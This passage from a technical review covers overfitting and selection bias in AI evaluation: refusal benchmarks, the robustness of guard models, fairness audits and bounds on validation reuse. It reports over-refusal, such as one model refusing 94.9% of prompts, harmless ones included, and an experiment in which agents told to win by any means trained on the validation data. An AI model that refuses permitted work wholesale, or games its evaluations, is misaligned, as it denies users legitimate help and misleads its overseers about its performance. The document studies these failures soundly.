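$$J = \text{refusal rate on dual-use prompts} - \text{refusal rate on harmless prompts},$$

which is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 ranked first, with refusals on 94.9% of all prompts. Even if it refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, it must also have refused about 85% of the harmless ones, so its J can't be above about 0.15.

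J measures whether a model distinguishes levels of risk, which is not quite the same as making the right decision. The dual-use prompts in the main set describe legitimate research, and a developer could reasonably want a model to help with some of them. Half of the 18 frontier models in the study often gave partial help with warnings, which a yes-or-no refusal score can't capture. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly argues for training models to give safe partial answers and for judging the output instead of the refusal. Its main safety metric is the share of answers that don't break policy, so a model that refused everything would still get a perfect score.

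### Public prompts and new ones

Developers can read public benchmarks, and the prompts may end up in training data, so a model may handle the published prompts well but similar requests badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested this on ten guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. It used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

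Besides being more familiar, the public set has about 500 harmless prompts, compared with only 10 in the new set, so a guard that rarely flags anything does much better on the public set. The published accuracies allow a rough correction, shown in the last column below, which covers only harmful prompts. The new set has a range because it isn't clear how many of the 10 harmless prompts each guard got right.

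| Guard model | All prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts only, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | about 90% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | about 84% → 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | about 22% → 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is still more than 50 points, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain it. The mix explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent drop, because this guard misses most harmful prompts in both sets.

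A more serious objection is that the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote them to be difficult to recognise as harmful and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. The study therefore can't show whether guards score lower on them because they memorised the public prompts, because the new styles are unfamiliar, or because they lack the ability to detect harmful requests. Separating these explanations would require new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. The results do show that a score of 91% on public prompts is weak evidence of how a guard will handle a different kind of harmful request.

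The size of this drop would be another poor target, though Young recommends judging guards mainly by it. A guard that flipped a coin would have no drop. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and it correctly passed only 65.7% of harmless prompts. Accuracy on the new prompts alone would be no better, since a guard that blocked everything would score 93%.

### Replacing a worn-out test and hiding prompts

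When nearly every model passes a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise. OpenAI added a harder "challenge" set to its standard refusal test in an earlier system card. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, it reported that recent models did almost perfectly on the standard set, which was no longer useful for detecting small changes. It said it would soon stop publishing results for that set.

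The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of longer conversations modelled on real use and left much more room for models' scores to differ. On threatening hate speech, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.724 out of 1. One of the GPT-5 models did about as badly, significantly worse than its predecessor GPT-4o.

OpenAI built the new, harder set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates aren't representative of ordinary traffic. Choosing prompts this way can also favour a new model. If the new model fails as often as the old one but on different requests, a test made from the old model's failures will make the new one look safer.

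In OpenAI's August 2026 report, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in live online experiments. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, or the experiments may have included too few such conversations to reveal it. OpenAI says it will investigate.

Keeping some prompts secret prevents developers from training on them. *RefusalBench* publishes its 141 main prompts but withholds another 15, mainly as a safety precaution. These 15 ask for plainly harmful help that any well-calibrated model should refuse. The table shows refusal rates on both sets for the models at the top and bottom of the public ranking.

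| Model | Public research prompts | Hidden harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Three of these models refuse almost nothing in the public set. Their results on the hidden set rule out good judgment as the explanation, which would otherwise be plausible because most of the public prompts are acceptable or debatable. But the comparison can't show whether models have memorised the public prompts, because the hidden prompts ask for something different. Testing for memorisation would require writing one large pool of prompts and dividing it at random into a public half and a hidden half.

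Fifteen is also a very small number of prompts. Weidener and colleagues asked each one five times and report a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for the refusal rate of models that refused all 75 times. That interval treats the 75 answers as independent. If a model always treats the same prompt the same way, there are only 15 independent results, and the lower limit falls to about 80%.

### Robust accuracy and bias tests

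The same problem affected robustness scores in image recognition. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Developers used to run this training to the end, because longer training rarely hurts ordinary accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer training does hurt robustness. On the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error rate on attacked training images kept falling.

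Their remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on attacked validation images. This matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate training methods proposed by then. Some of those methods probably looked better only because their inventors compared them with a network that had trained for too long.

Later work reduced the overfitting itself. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) altered the training images more heavily and averaged the network's parameters over training. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added artificial images from a diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. More data therefore helps, as expected if the overfitting comes from a limited sample. But more data doesn't help if the test's attack is too weak to expose a network's mistakes. Beyer and colleagues blame such faulty evaluations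 for part of the field's slow progress.

Standard tests of bias in language models may not measure the right thing. They typically look at a short response, such as which pronoun a model links with an occupation. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared these tests with RUTEd ("realistic use and tangible effects") evaluations. They adapted three standard measures of gender bias to bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners, which are longer texts of the kind people actually request.

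The standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was the least biased in realistic use no more often than chance. The study covers one kind of bias and a limited number of models, so it could have missed a weak relationship. But it provides no evidence that the standard score is a useful guide for developers who want to select on bias. They would do better to score candidates on the kind of text their users will ask for.

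## Why repeated use of a validation set often does little harm

Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for years. This is adaptive reuse, because they choose each new candidate based on earlier scores on the same data. In the worst case, adaptive reuse can inflate a score far more than picking the best of many candidates does. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 55%. But if the person reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the combined answers will score about 79%, because each score contains a little information about the correct answers. The same combined answers will score about 50% on any other such test.

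In ordinary research, repeated use of a validation set seldom causes severe overfitting. Model rankings on old benchmarks have mostly remained valid, competing models tend to make the same mistakes, and successful training methods are usually simple to describe. But nearly all the evidence concerns predictive performance on large samples, while a fairness score can depend on a few dozen people.

### Rankings that survived new test sets

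*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence from benchmarks. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new tests, but the models that scored higher on the old tests mostly scored higher on the new ones too. If researchers had only been fitting the old tests, the later models would have lost their lead on the new ones. Most of the drop therefore probably had another cause, such as slightly harder images.

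In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants can check a public leaderboard as often as the rules allow, but separate data decide the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

These results give more reason to trust a developer's choice of model than the score the developer reports, because inflated scores can still rank models correctly. Results across many contests can also hide individual failures, such as the searches in Schneider and colleagues' records that ended with a worse model than the first one tried.

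### Models that make the same mistakes

One explanation, from Mania and colleagues (2019), is that the models people submit in practice agree on most cases. The more they agree, the less harm reuse can do. For the same reason, selection bias is smaller when developers score similar candidates on the same data.

However, models that agree on most cases overall may still disagree often within a small subgroup. Two versions of the lender's model could agree on 99.6% of 10,000 applicants and still disagree on all 40 people in the smallest subgroup who would repay. A search for the smallest gap can also go wrong because of errors the models share, as in the earlier example of 40 easy cases.

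In 2019, Feldman and colleagues found that reusing a test set can do less damage when each case has many possible answers, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Decisions about whether to approve a loan or refuse a request have only two outcomes, so fairness and refusal tests get little of this protection.

### Why short descriptions limit overfitting

A developer may look at hundreds of validation scores, but the model they choose can often be described briefly, by its type of network, optimiser, learning rate and a few other settings. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed estimating overfitting from the shortest description that would let an expert rebuild the model, if the expert knew the field but nothing learned from the test set. A short description can hold little information about the quirks of particular test cases, which limits how much the model can have overfit to them.

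The underlying theorem comes from work by Dwork and colleagues in 2015. Let M be a finite set of descriptions, fixed before anyone sees the validation data. Each description m must determine a model h_m without further use of those data. For any model h, let R̂(h) be its average loss on n validation cases and R(h) its true average loss, with the loss on each case between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

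$$|\hat{R}(h_m) - R(h_m)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|M|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a single fixed model, the chance that the measured loss is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of |M| models is off by that much is therefore at most 2|M|e^(−2nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. It holds however the developer searched, because the search could only end at one of |M| models.

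Suppose the description is a prompt of at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. With 5,000 validation cases, the bound at 95% confidence is about 20 percentage points. This bound is very loose because it assigns a nonsense string the same probability as a sensible recipe. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and use prompt length mainly as a practical measure of how far they can compress a strategy.

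### One bit per model

A tighter bound is possible if the developer limits what the search can learn about the validation data. Bertran and colleagues adapt the Ladder, a method that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards. The original reports a rounded score whenever a model improves on the best so far. The newer version gives only a yes or no:

1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of models T and the maximum number of improvements K.
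2. Score each submitted model on the validation set, but keep the score hidden.
3. If the model beats the best so far, store it and answer 1. Otherwise, answer 0.
4. Stop after T models or K improvements, whichever comes first.

If five models have validation errors of 0.30, 0.27, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.26, the answers are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The first answer is always 1 because there is nothing to beat. The third improvement therefore depends on which two of the other four answers are 1, and there are only six possibilities. In general, the number of possible answer sequences behind the j-th improvement is at most

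$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

Putting N_j into the theorem in place of |M| gives

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

where δ_j is the part of the allowed failure probability assigned to that improvement. With 50 models, seven improvements, 5,000 validation cases and 95% confidence overall, the bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 points for the seventh. If the search saw 49 exact scores before submitting its fiftieth model, the same method of counting would give a bound of about 20 points.

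The bound holds only if the developer fixes T and K in advance, because choosing them after seeing the answers would be another form of selection.

### Research agents and 32-token prompts

Bertran and colleagues tested both ideas on AI agents, which they could reset between searches so that no information carried over. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus. The eight datasets covered census incomes, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and a reward model trained on human preferences.

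In the first experiment, an "explorer" agent wrote training code, trained models and saw their validation scores for up to several hundred rounds. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent condensed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" agent then built a model from that prompt and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or the validation set.

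There were 41 such checkpoints, and on 38 of them, with either prompt length, the reproducer's validation score was equal to the explorer's, better, or at most 5% worse. Of the other three, two were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. For one language model, with about 30 settings changed from their defaults, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens. Performance fell sharply at eight tokens, when the prompt no longer had room for the batch size and some details of the network.

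The prompts did carry useful information. When the researchers gave reproducers an empty prompt on six datasets, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

The 5% margin is too wide to detect mild overfitting. If an explorer's model scored 94%, a reproducer's model could score 89.3% and still count as a match. The explorer's own models provide more direct evidence. Their validation scores stayed close to their scores on fresh data throughout the search on all eight datasets.

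In the second experiment, the explorer saw only the ladder's yes-or-no answers. On all eight datasets, its final models did as well on fresh data as those of an explorer that saw full scores, or slightly better. For the five classification tasks, the researchers used a version of the bound that is tighter when accuracy is far from 50%. This bound allowed errors of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the measured gaps between validation and fresh data were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

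Claude may have seen some of these public datasets during its original training, and neither bottleneck would limit what it learned from them then. The small gaps and the poor results with very short prompts are evidence against this explanation, but the researchers say that only data collected after the model's training could test it more directly.

### Agents that were free to cheat

If an agent's gains come from peculiarities of the validation set, a new agent without access to that set should not be able to reproduce them. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation examples. On several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, changes that make memorising more rewarding.

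The agents overfitted on a large scale, mostly by training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short at all 38 of these, and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce was therefore a good warning of severe overfitting, though it gave some false alarms.

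The experiment changed the instructions, the access to data and sometimes the data themselves, so it can't show what the aggressive instruction would have done alone. Training on validation examples is also much cruder than choosing a model that scored well by chance. An agent that sees only scores can't train on the examples, and a test that catches such training could easily miss a selection bias of one or two points.

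### The same bound with 40 people

None of the eight tasks selected models for fairness, but the formula applies to any rate measured on a sample. Suppose the lender runs the same ladder, with 50 models and up to seven improvements, to raise the true positive rate of the subgroup with 40 people who would repay. The calculated bound is about 27 points for the first improvement and 53 points for the seventh. Even with the tighter version of the bound, a seventh improvement with a measured rate of 80% could have a true rate anywhere from about 29% to over 99%. To bring the seventh improvement's bound back to 4.7 points, the lender would need 5,000 people in the subgroup who would repay, or 1.25 million applicants at the present proportions.

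A loose bound can't rule out overfitting, but it isn't evidence of overfitting either, and the actual error may be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier example of 100 independent models with a true positive rate of 80%, the best model's measured rate on 40 people was about 14 points too high, while the theorem's limit for choosing among 100 models is about 32 points.

The calculation does weaken the argument from short descriptions. A developer who keeps the fairest of 200 saved copies of a network can describe the choice with a single number, such as "copy 137", but 200 options are plenty for finding a lucky result among 40 people. The theorem's limit is 34 points for 40 people, compared with 3 points for 5,000.

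A short description also doesn't protect against a poor proxy. "Refuse every request" is three words long, and another agent could reproduce that strategy perfectly. The theorem bounds the difference between a score on the validation set and the same score on the population the set was drawn from. It doesn't cover a move to a different population or a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Agents that searched for fairer models

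*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on fairness. It tested six AI research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. Each agent made 100 attempts to improve an existing method and saw only validation results. The benchmark software then took the version with the best validation score and tested it once on held-out data. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and worked on each task three times.

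Two of the tasks concerned fairness. On COMPAS, the agents started from adversarial debiasing and had to reduce the average odds difference between racial groups (the average of the differences in true and false positive rates). On Adult, they started from ordinary logistic regression and had to reduce the demographic parity difference. They were also supposed to preserve accuracy. The table shows the average reduction on held-out data.

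| Agent | COMPAS, starting at 0.240 | Adult, starting at 0.173 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.231 | 0.162 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Autoresearch | 0.218 | 0.170 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| AIRA | 0.136 | 0.152 |

On the Adult dataset, every agent removed at least 88% of the measured disparity, and two removed nearly all of it. This is good evidence that an automated search on a fairness score can find gains that hold on new people from the same source. The starting models left a lot of room for improvement, which helped. The results of a search among models that are already nearly fair would be harder to trust.

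Zou and colleagues recorded any result worse than the starting model as zero, so the COMPAS averages hide some failures. The spread of the results implies that OpenEvolve and AIRA each had one run out of three with no recorded gain, and those runs could have made the model less fair. The scores also measure only disparity, so they don't show how much accuracy the agents gave up within the task's limits.

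The difference between validation and test improvement is reported only as an average across all 18 tasks, so we can't tell how much of the validation gain was lost on the fairness tasks. For each agent, the average difference was between 0.025 and 0.045 in either direction, which is 13% to 30% of the agent's average improvement on the test data.

### What agents lose by selecting on validation scores

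Losses are larger on MLE-bench, where agents compete in past Kaggle contests. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues compared using validation scores and test scores to choose an agent's final entry from all the solutions it had produced. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

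Not all of that difference is overfitting. Choosing by test score is impossible in practice. The highest of many test scores is also partly due to luck, so some of the 9 to 13 points would disappear on another test set.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy evaluation caused much of the trouble. In earlier systems, each agent split the data its own way and reported its own score. A solution could win because its split was easy or because a bug in its scoring code gave it a perfect score. They therefore used the same split for all candidates. Agents trained on 80% of the labelled data, and a separate program scored their solutions on a hidden 10% to guide the search. The program used the last 10% only to choose the final entry.

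The test covered 30 contests and measured percentile rank, the agent's simulated position on the human leaderboard. With self-reported scores, the average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of searching did not improve it. With the fixed split, the average rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72.

They then checked whether agents had overfitted the 10% of the data that guided the search. Overfitting should have made final entries chosen on those data perform worse as the search went on, but their test performance kept rising. Choosing on those data was also almost as good as choosing on the untouched 10%. After 24 hours, both choices were about 4 percentile points below the best choice by test score. The researchers conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, not memorising data, though they expect that true overfitting could still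 appear with more computing power.

The evidence against memorisation is good, but the new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels, prevented agents from misreporting scores and reduced the effect of bugs all at once, so the improvement can't be credited to less noise alone. The improvement also doesn't show how much of the 9 to 13 points was noise, because those points are medal rates and the new results are percentile ranks. Noise can also do harm. If a search keeps a solution because its split was easy, that is selection bias, even if no agent memorised any examples.

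*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the loss for several ways of organising a search. Agents based on GLM 5.2 had 24 hours for each of 29 contests. The selection gap below is the difference, in percentile points, between the solution with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.

| Search method | Best by validation | Best by test | Selection gap |
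|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always improve the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always improve the best solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance good solutions with less explored ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The best solution from independent attempts was about as good as the best from the long session, but the agents were much worse at identifying it. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that scores from independent attempts aren't comparable because each attempt designs its own validation split, whereas one long session tends to reuse the same split. This fits the earlier calculation for language models, in which giving each candidate different questions greatly increased selection bias.

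They also tried to reduce the gap for independent attempts, using a shorter limit of 12 hours.

| Change | Best by validation | Best by test | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden, fixed validation split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared starting solution and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared starting solution had the smallest selection gap, but mainly because the best available solution was worse. The solution the agents would submit was no better than before. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish which change is best, but the table shows why a developer shouldn't judge a procedure by its selection gap alone.

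The hidden split brought no visible benefit here, although it brought a large gain with AIRA2. One likely reason is that these attempts were independent, so a misleading score could affect only the final choice. In AIRA2, the agents also used scores to choose which solutions to develop further, so one misleadingly high score could misdirect all the work that built on that solution. The hidden split also left less data for training.

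Having agents work in groups could make selection even harder. On 14 of the more demanding contests, Brilliantov and colleagues compared one long session with three parallel sessions whose agents could message each other. The best solution by test score reached a similar percentile in both setups, 69.3 with one session and 68.6 with three. But the solution chosen by validation score fell from 66.5 to 58.9, which widened the selection gap from 2.8 points to 9.7.

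## Procedures that keep a score informative

Most remedies for an overfitted fairness score use up data from small subgroups. Before starting a model search, a developer should therefore work out how many cases a reliable check needs.

### Planning the number of cases

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) give a formula for this in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. To detect a true gap of τ between two groups when a gap of U is tolerable, an auditor needs a total of

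$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\tau-U)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{p_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{1-p_1}\right)$$

people, where p_1 is the share of the sample that comes from group 1 and z_q is the value below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm (α) and an 80% chance of detecting the gap (1 − β), the numerator is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85. For a true positive rate,

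$$\sigma_g^2 = \frac{\text{TPR}_g(1-\text{TPR}_g)}{\text{share of group } g \text{ who would repay}}.$$

The division is there because people who would default add nothing to the estimate.

Suppose that among a lender's 10,000 validation applicants, 4,000 majority members and 40 subgroup members would repay. A model approves 80% of the majority members who would repay, and the lender requires the same rate for the subgroup members who would.

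| True gap | Subgroup members needed who would repay | Applicants needed at present proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 166 | 41,500 |
| 5 points | 594 | 148,000 |
| 2 points | 3,400 | 850,000 |

With only 40 such people, the lender has about an 11% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

Oversampling the subgroup can reduce the total sample needed. The total is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its σ. For a 5-point gap, this means about 8,000 applicants instead of the 148,000 needed under random sampling, but about 4,850 of them must come from the subgroup, compared with about 2,970 under random sampling. This plan suits an outside auditor who pays for every case. A lender that already has plenty of majority records should focus on finding more subgroup members.

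The required number of cases also depends on the metric. Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict high incomes. Detecting the model's 11-point gap in true positive rate between white and Black people would take 1,379 cases, but detecting its 9-point gap in the rate of positive predictions would take only 855.

These figures apply to testing one model that the developer has already chosen. To test 100 candidates with the same overall risk of a false alarm, the lender could divide the 5% by 100. It would then need about 1,400 subgroup members who would repay instead of 594. The larger sample would be expensive to collect, but it is only about 2.4 times the original for 100 times as many candidates.

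Finding no gap doesn't prove that a model is fair, so Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might reverse the hypotheses and have to show that the gap is within the tolerance. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points, the lender would need about 550 subgroup members who would repay, assuming its model has no gap.

### Tests that adapt to subgroup size

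A fixed limit of 10 points treats a gap measured on 20 people in the same way as one measured on 20,000. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace it with a significance test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. To compare approval rates, the auditor follows these steps:

1. Count the approvals and rejections inside the subgroup and outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate a 95% interval for the difference in approval rates from the normal distribution.
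3. If any count is lower, start from a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four shares as equally plausible. Update it with the counts, draw many plausible differences, and take the middle 95% of them.
4. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

The same method works for true positive rates if the auditor counts only people who would repay. Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of such people in the majority. The test then reports a disparity if the model approves 26 of the 40 in the subgroup (65%), but not if it approves 28 (70%).

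For very small subgroups, no result could establish a disparity. Suppose a model rejects a share q of all applicants and every one of the n members of a subgroup. With the flat prior, and ignoring the small uncertainty about q, the test reports a disparity only if

$$q^{\,n+1} < 0.025.$$

| Share of all applicants rejected | Smallest subgroup in which the test could show unfavourable treatment |
|---|---|
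| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

Ferrara and colleagues report the same minimum of 35 for a 90% rejection rate. These sizes are enough only when the model rejects the whole subgroup, so detecting a more ordinary disparity takes many more people.

They compared their test with a fixed 10-point limit, using 20 random splits each of the COMPAS and Adult datasets. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the disparity exceeded the fixed limit in about half the splits, but the new test found no significant disparity in any. For one large Adult subgroup, the new test detected a small disparity that the fixed limit missed.

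The consistent result for the small subgroup may only mean that the test had little power. If the test were used to select models, it would pass them easily when data are scarce, as the optimist's rule for minimum scores does. In large groups, it would detect gaps that may be too small to matter, such as a gap of about half a point when each group has 50,000 people and approval rates are near 80%. The lender still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

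### Selecting on a confidence bound

Another remedy puts the burden of proof on the model. To enforce a 5-point limit, the developer requires the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within 5 points of zero. At 95% confidence, the measured gap can then be at most

$$5 - 1.645\,\sigma,$$

where σ is its standard error in points.

The earlier search produced 100 fair models with a true gap of 2 points and 900 unfair ones with a true gap of 10. With a standard error of 1.75 points, selecting on the measured gap passed 96 fair models and two unfair ones. Using the confidence bound instead lowers the largest measured gap that passes to 2.1 points, so about 52 fair models pass and almost certainly no unfair ones. With a standard error of 7 points, no model can pass, even with a measured gap of zero.

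The bound still needs a correction if the developer applies it to every candidate. For 1,000 candidates and 95% overall confidence, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 3.89, and no model could pass even with a standard error of 1.75. The developer can keep the multiplier at 1.645 by choosing one candidate on the validation set and calculating the bound once, on data that played no part in the choice.

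Thomas and colleagues (2019) built this into a general method in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, such as its fairness gap minus the permitted gap, and chooses a tolerable risk δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

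$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A typical version splits the data into candidate data and safety data. It uses the candidate data to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on g from the safety data. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable behaviour.

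In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of about 43,000 Brazilian students. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept this difference within the chosen limit, but often returned no model when they had little data. A company that gets no model must collect more data, loosen the limit, or keep its existing system, which may be unfair.

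The guarantee covers one complete run. A developer who gets no model may change the hyperparameters and try again on the same safety data. If every candidate is unacceptable, each has up to a 5% chance of passing, so with 20 independent tests the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Tests on the same safety data aren't independent, and the developer can learn from each failure what would pass. Using new safety data for each attempt prevents that learning, but the chance of at least one false pass still grows with the number of attempts. To keep the total risk within 5% over 20 attempts, a developer should divide it in advance, allowing 0.25% for each, and must use new safety data each time or a method that accounts for reuse.

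### Separate data for the model and its constraints

To keep a fairness limit from failing on new data, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* enforces it on data that the model didn't train on. Training minimises

$$\text{error} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cdot \text{violation}_i,$$

where each of the m fairness constraints has a weight w_i. One part of the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters on half of the data. Another part checks the constraints on the other half and raises the weight of any that the model violates. The constraint data therefore influence the model only through the m weights, however many parameters the model has. For idealised versions of the algorithm, the paper proves a limit on constraint overfitting that depends on m and the amount of constraint data but not on the model's complexity.

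The researchers compared this with using all the data for both purposes. The table shows test results for the version closest to their theory, averaged over 100 random splits. The violation is the amount by which the model missed its worst constraint, so a positive value means it broke at least one.

| Dataset | Error, shared → separate data | Largest violation, shared → separate data |
|---|---|---|
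| Communities and Crime | 17.3% → 19.9% | 0.022 → −0.008 |
| Business records | 22.2% → 22.1% | 0.073 → 0.072 |
| Adult | 15.6% → 16.9% | 0.011 → 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% → 37.8% | 0.038 → 0.004 |

Using separate data reduced the violations on three of the four datasets but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. On COMPAS, a model trained without constraints had a violation of 0.046, so enforcing the limit on shared data achieved very little.

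The method normally produces a set of models and picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which a lender may find hard to defend.

### A guarantee built into training

In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the true fairness gap from the training data, without setting any data aside, and train the classifier to minimise that limit. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the limit holds with high probability over the choice of sample.

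The developer starts with a probability distribution over models, the prior π, chosen before seeing the data. Training turns it into another distribution, the posterior ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), measures how far the data have moved it. An earlier bound, which the paper extends to several fairness metrics, has a simple form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true gap} \le \text{measured gap} + \sum_{g}\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(4\sqrt{m_g}/\delta)}{2m_g}},$$

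where m_g is the number of people in group g who count towards the metric. The margin grows when a group is small or when training has moved far from the prior. For the lender's 40 and 4,000 people, it is 31 points at 95% confidence even if training has changed nothing.

Bastian and colleagues derive a tighter bound by calculating upper and lower limits on each group's rate. The gap can't be larger than one group's upper limit minus the other's lower limit. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the bounds on error and on the gap. This discourages extra fitting that improves measured fairness by less than it widens the margin between the measured gap and its bound.

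The bound holds simultaneously for every posterior that training could produce from a given prior. A developer can therefore try several fairness weights on the same data and keep the model with the lowest bound without losing the guarantee. Trying different priors requires a small correction.

The researchers tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and medical spending data, using weighted votes of simple rules that each use a single feature. The bounds were close to the test results, except for the non-random version of the classifier on the medical data. The method currently handles only two groups and yes-or-no predictions, and these experiments don't show that it would work for large neural networks.

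They also identify a problem with fairness guarantees for classifiers that choose a model at random. Suppose one model approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin flip gives both groups a 50% approval rate and a gap of zero, even though each model discriminates completely. They therefore also derive a bound for a single fixed classifier.

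### Testing whether a fairer algorithm exists

A disparate impact case often depends on whether an existing algorithm can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm is more accurate for both groups and also has a smaller disparity.

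1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a candidate algorithm, by any method fixed in advance.
3. On the other part, test separately whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and whether its disparity is smaller. Keep the largest of the three p-values, since all three claims must hold.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median of the p-values.
5. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the median is below 2.5%.

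The halving of 5% follows from Markov's inequality. If no improvement exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 2.5%, so the expected share of splits that do is at most 2.5%. The chance that at least half of the splits do is then at most 0.025 / 0.5 = 5%, however strongly their results depend on each other.

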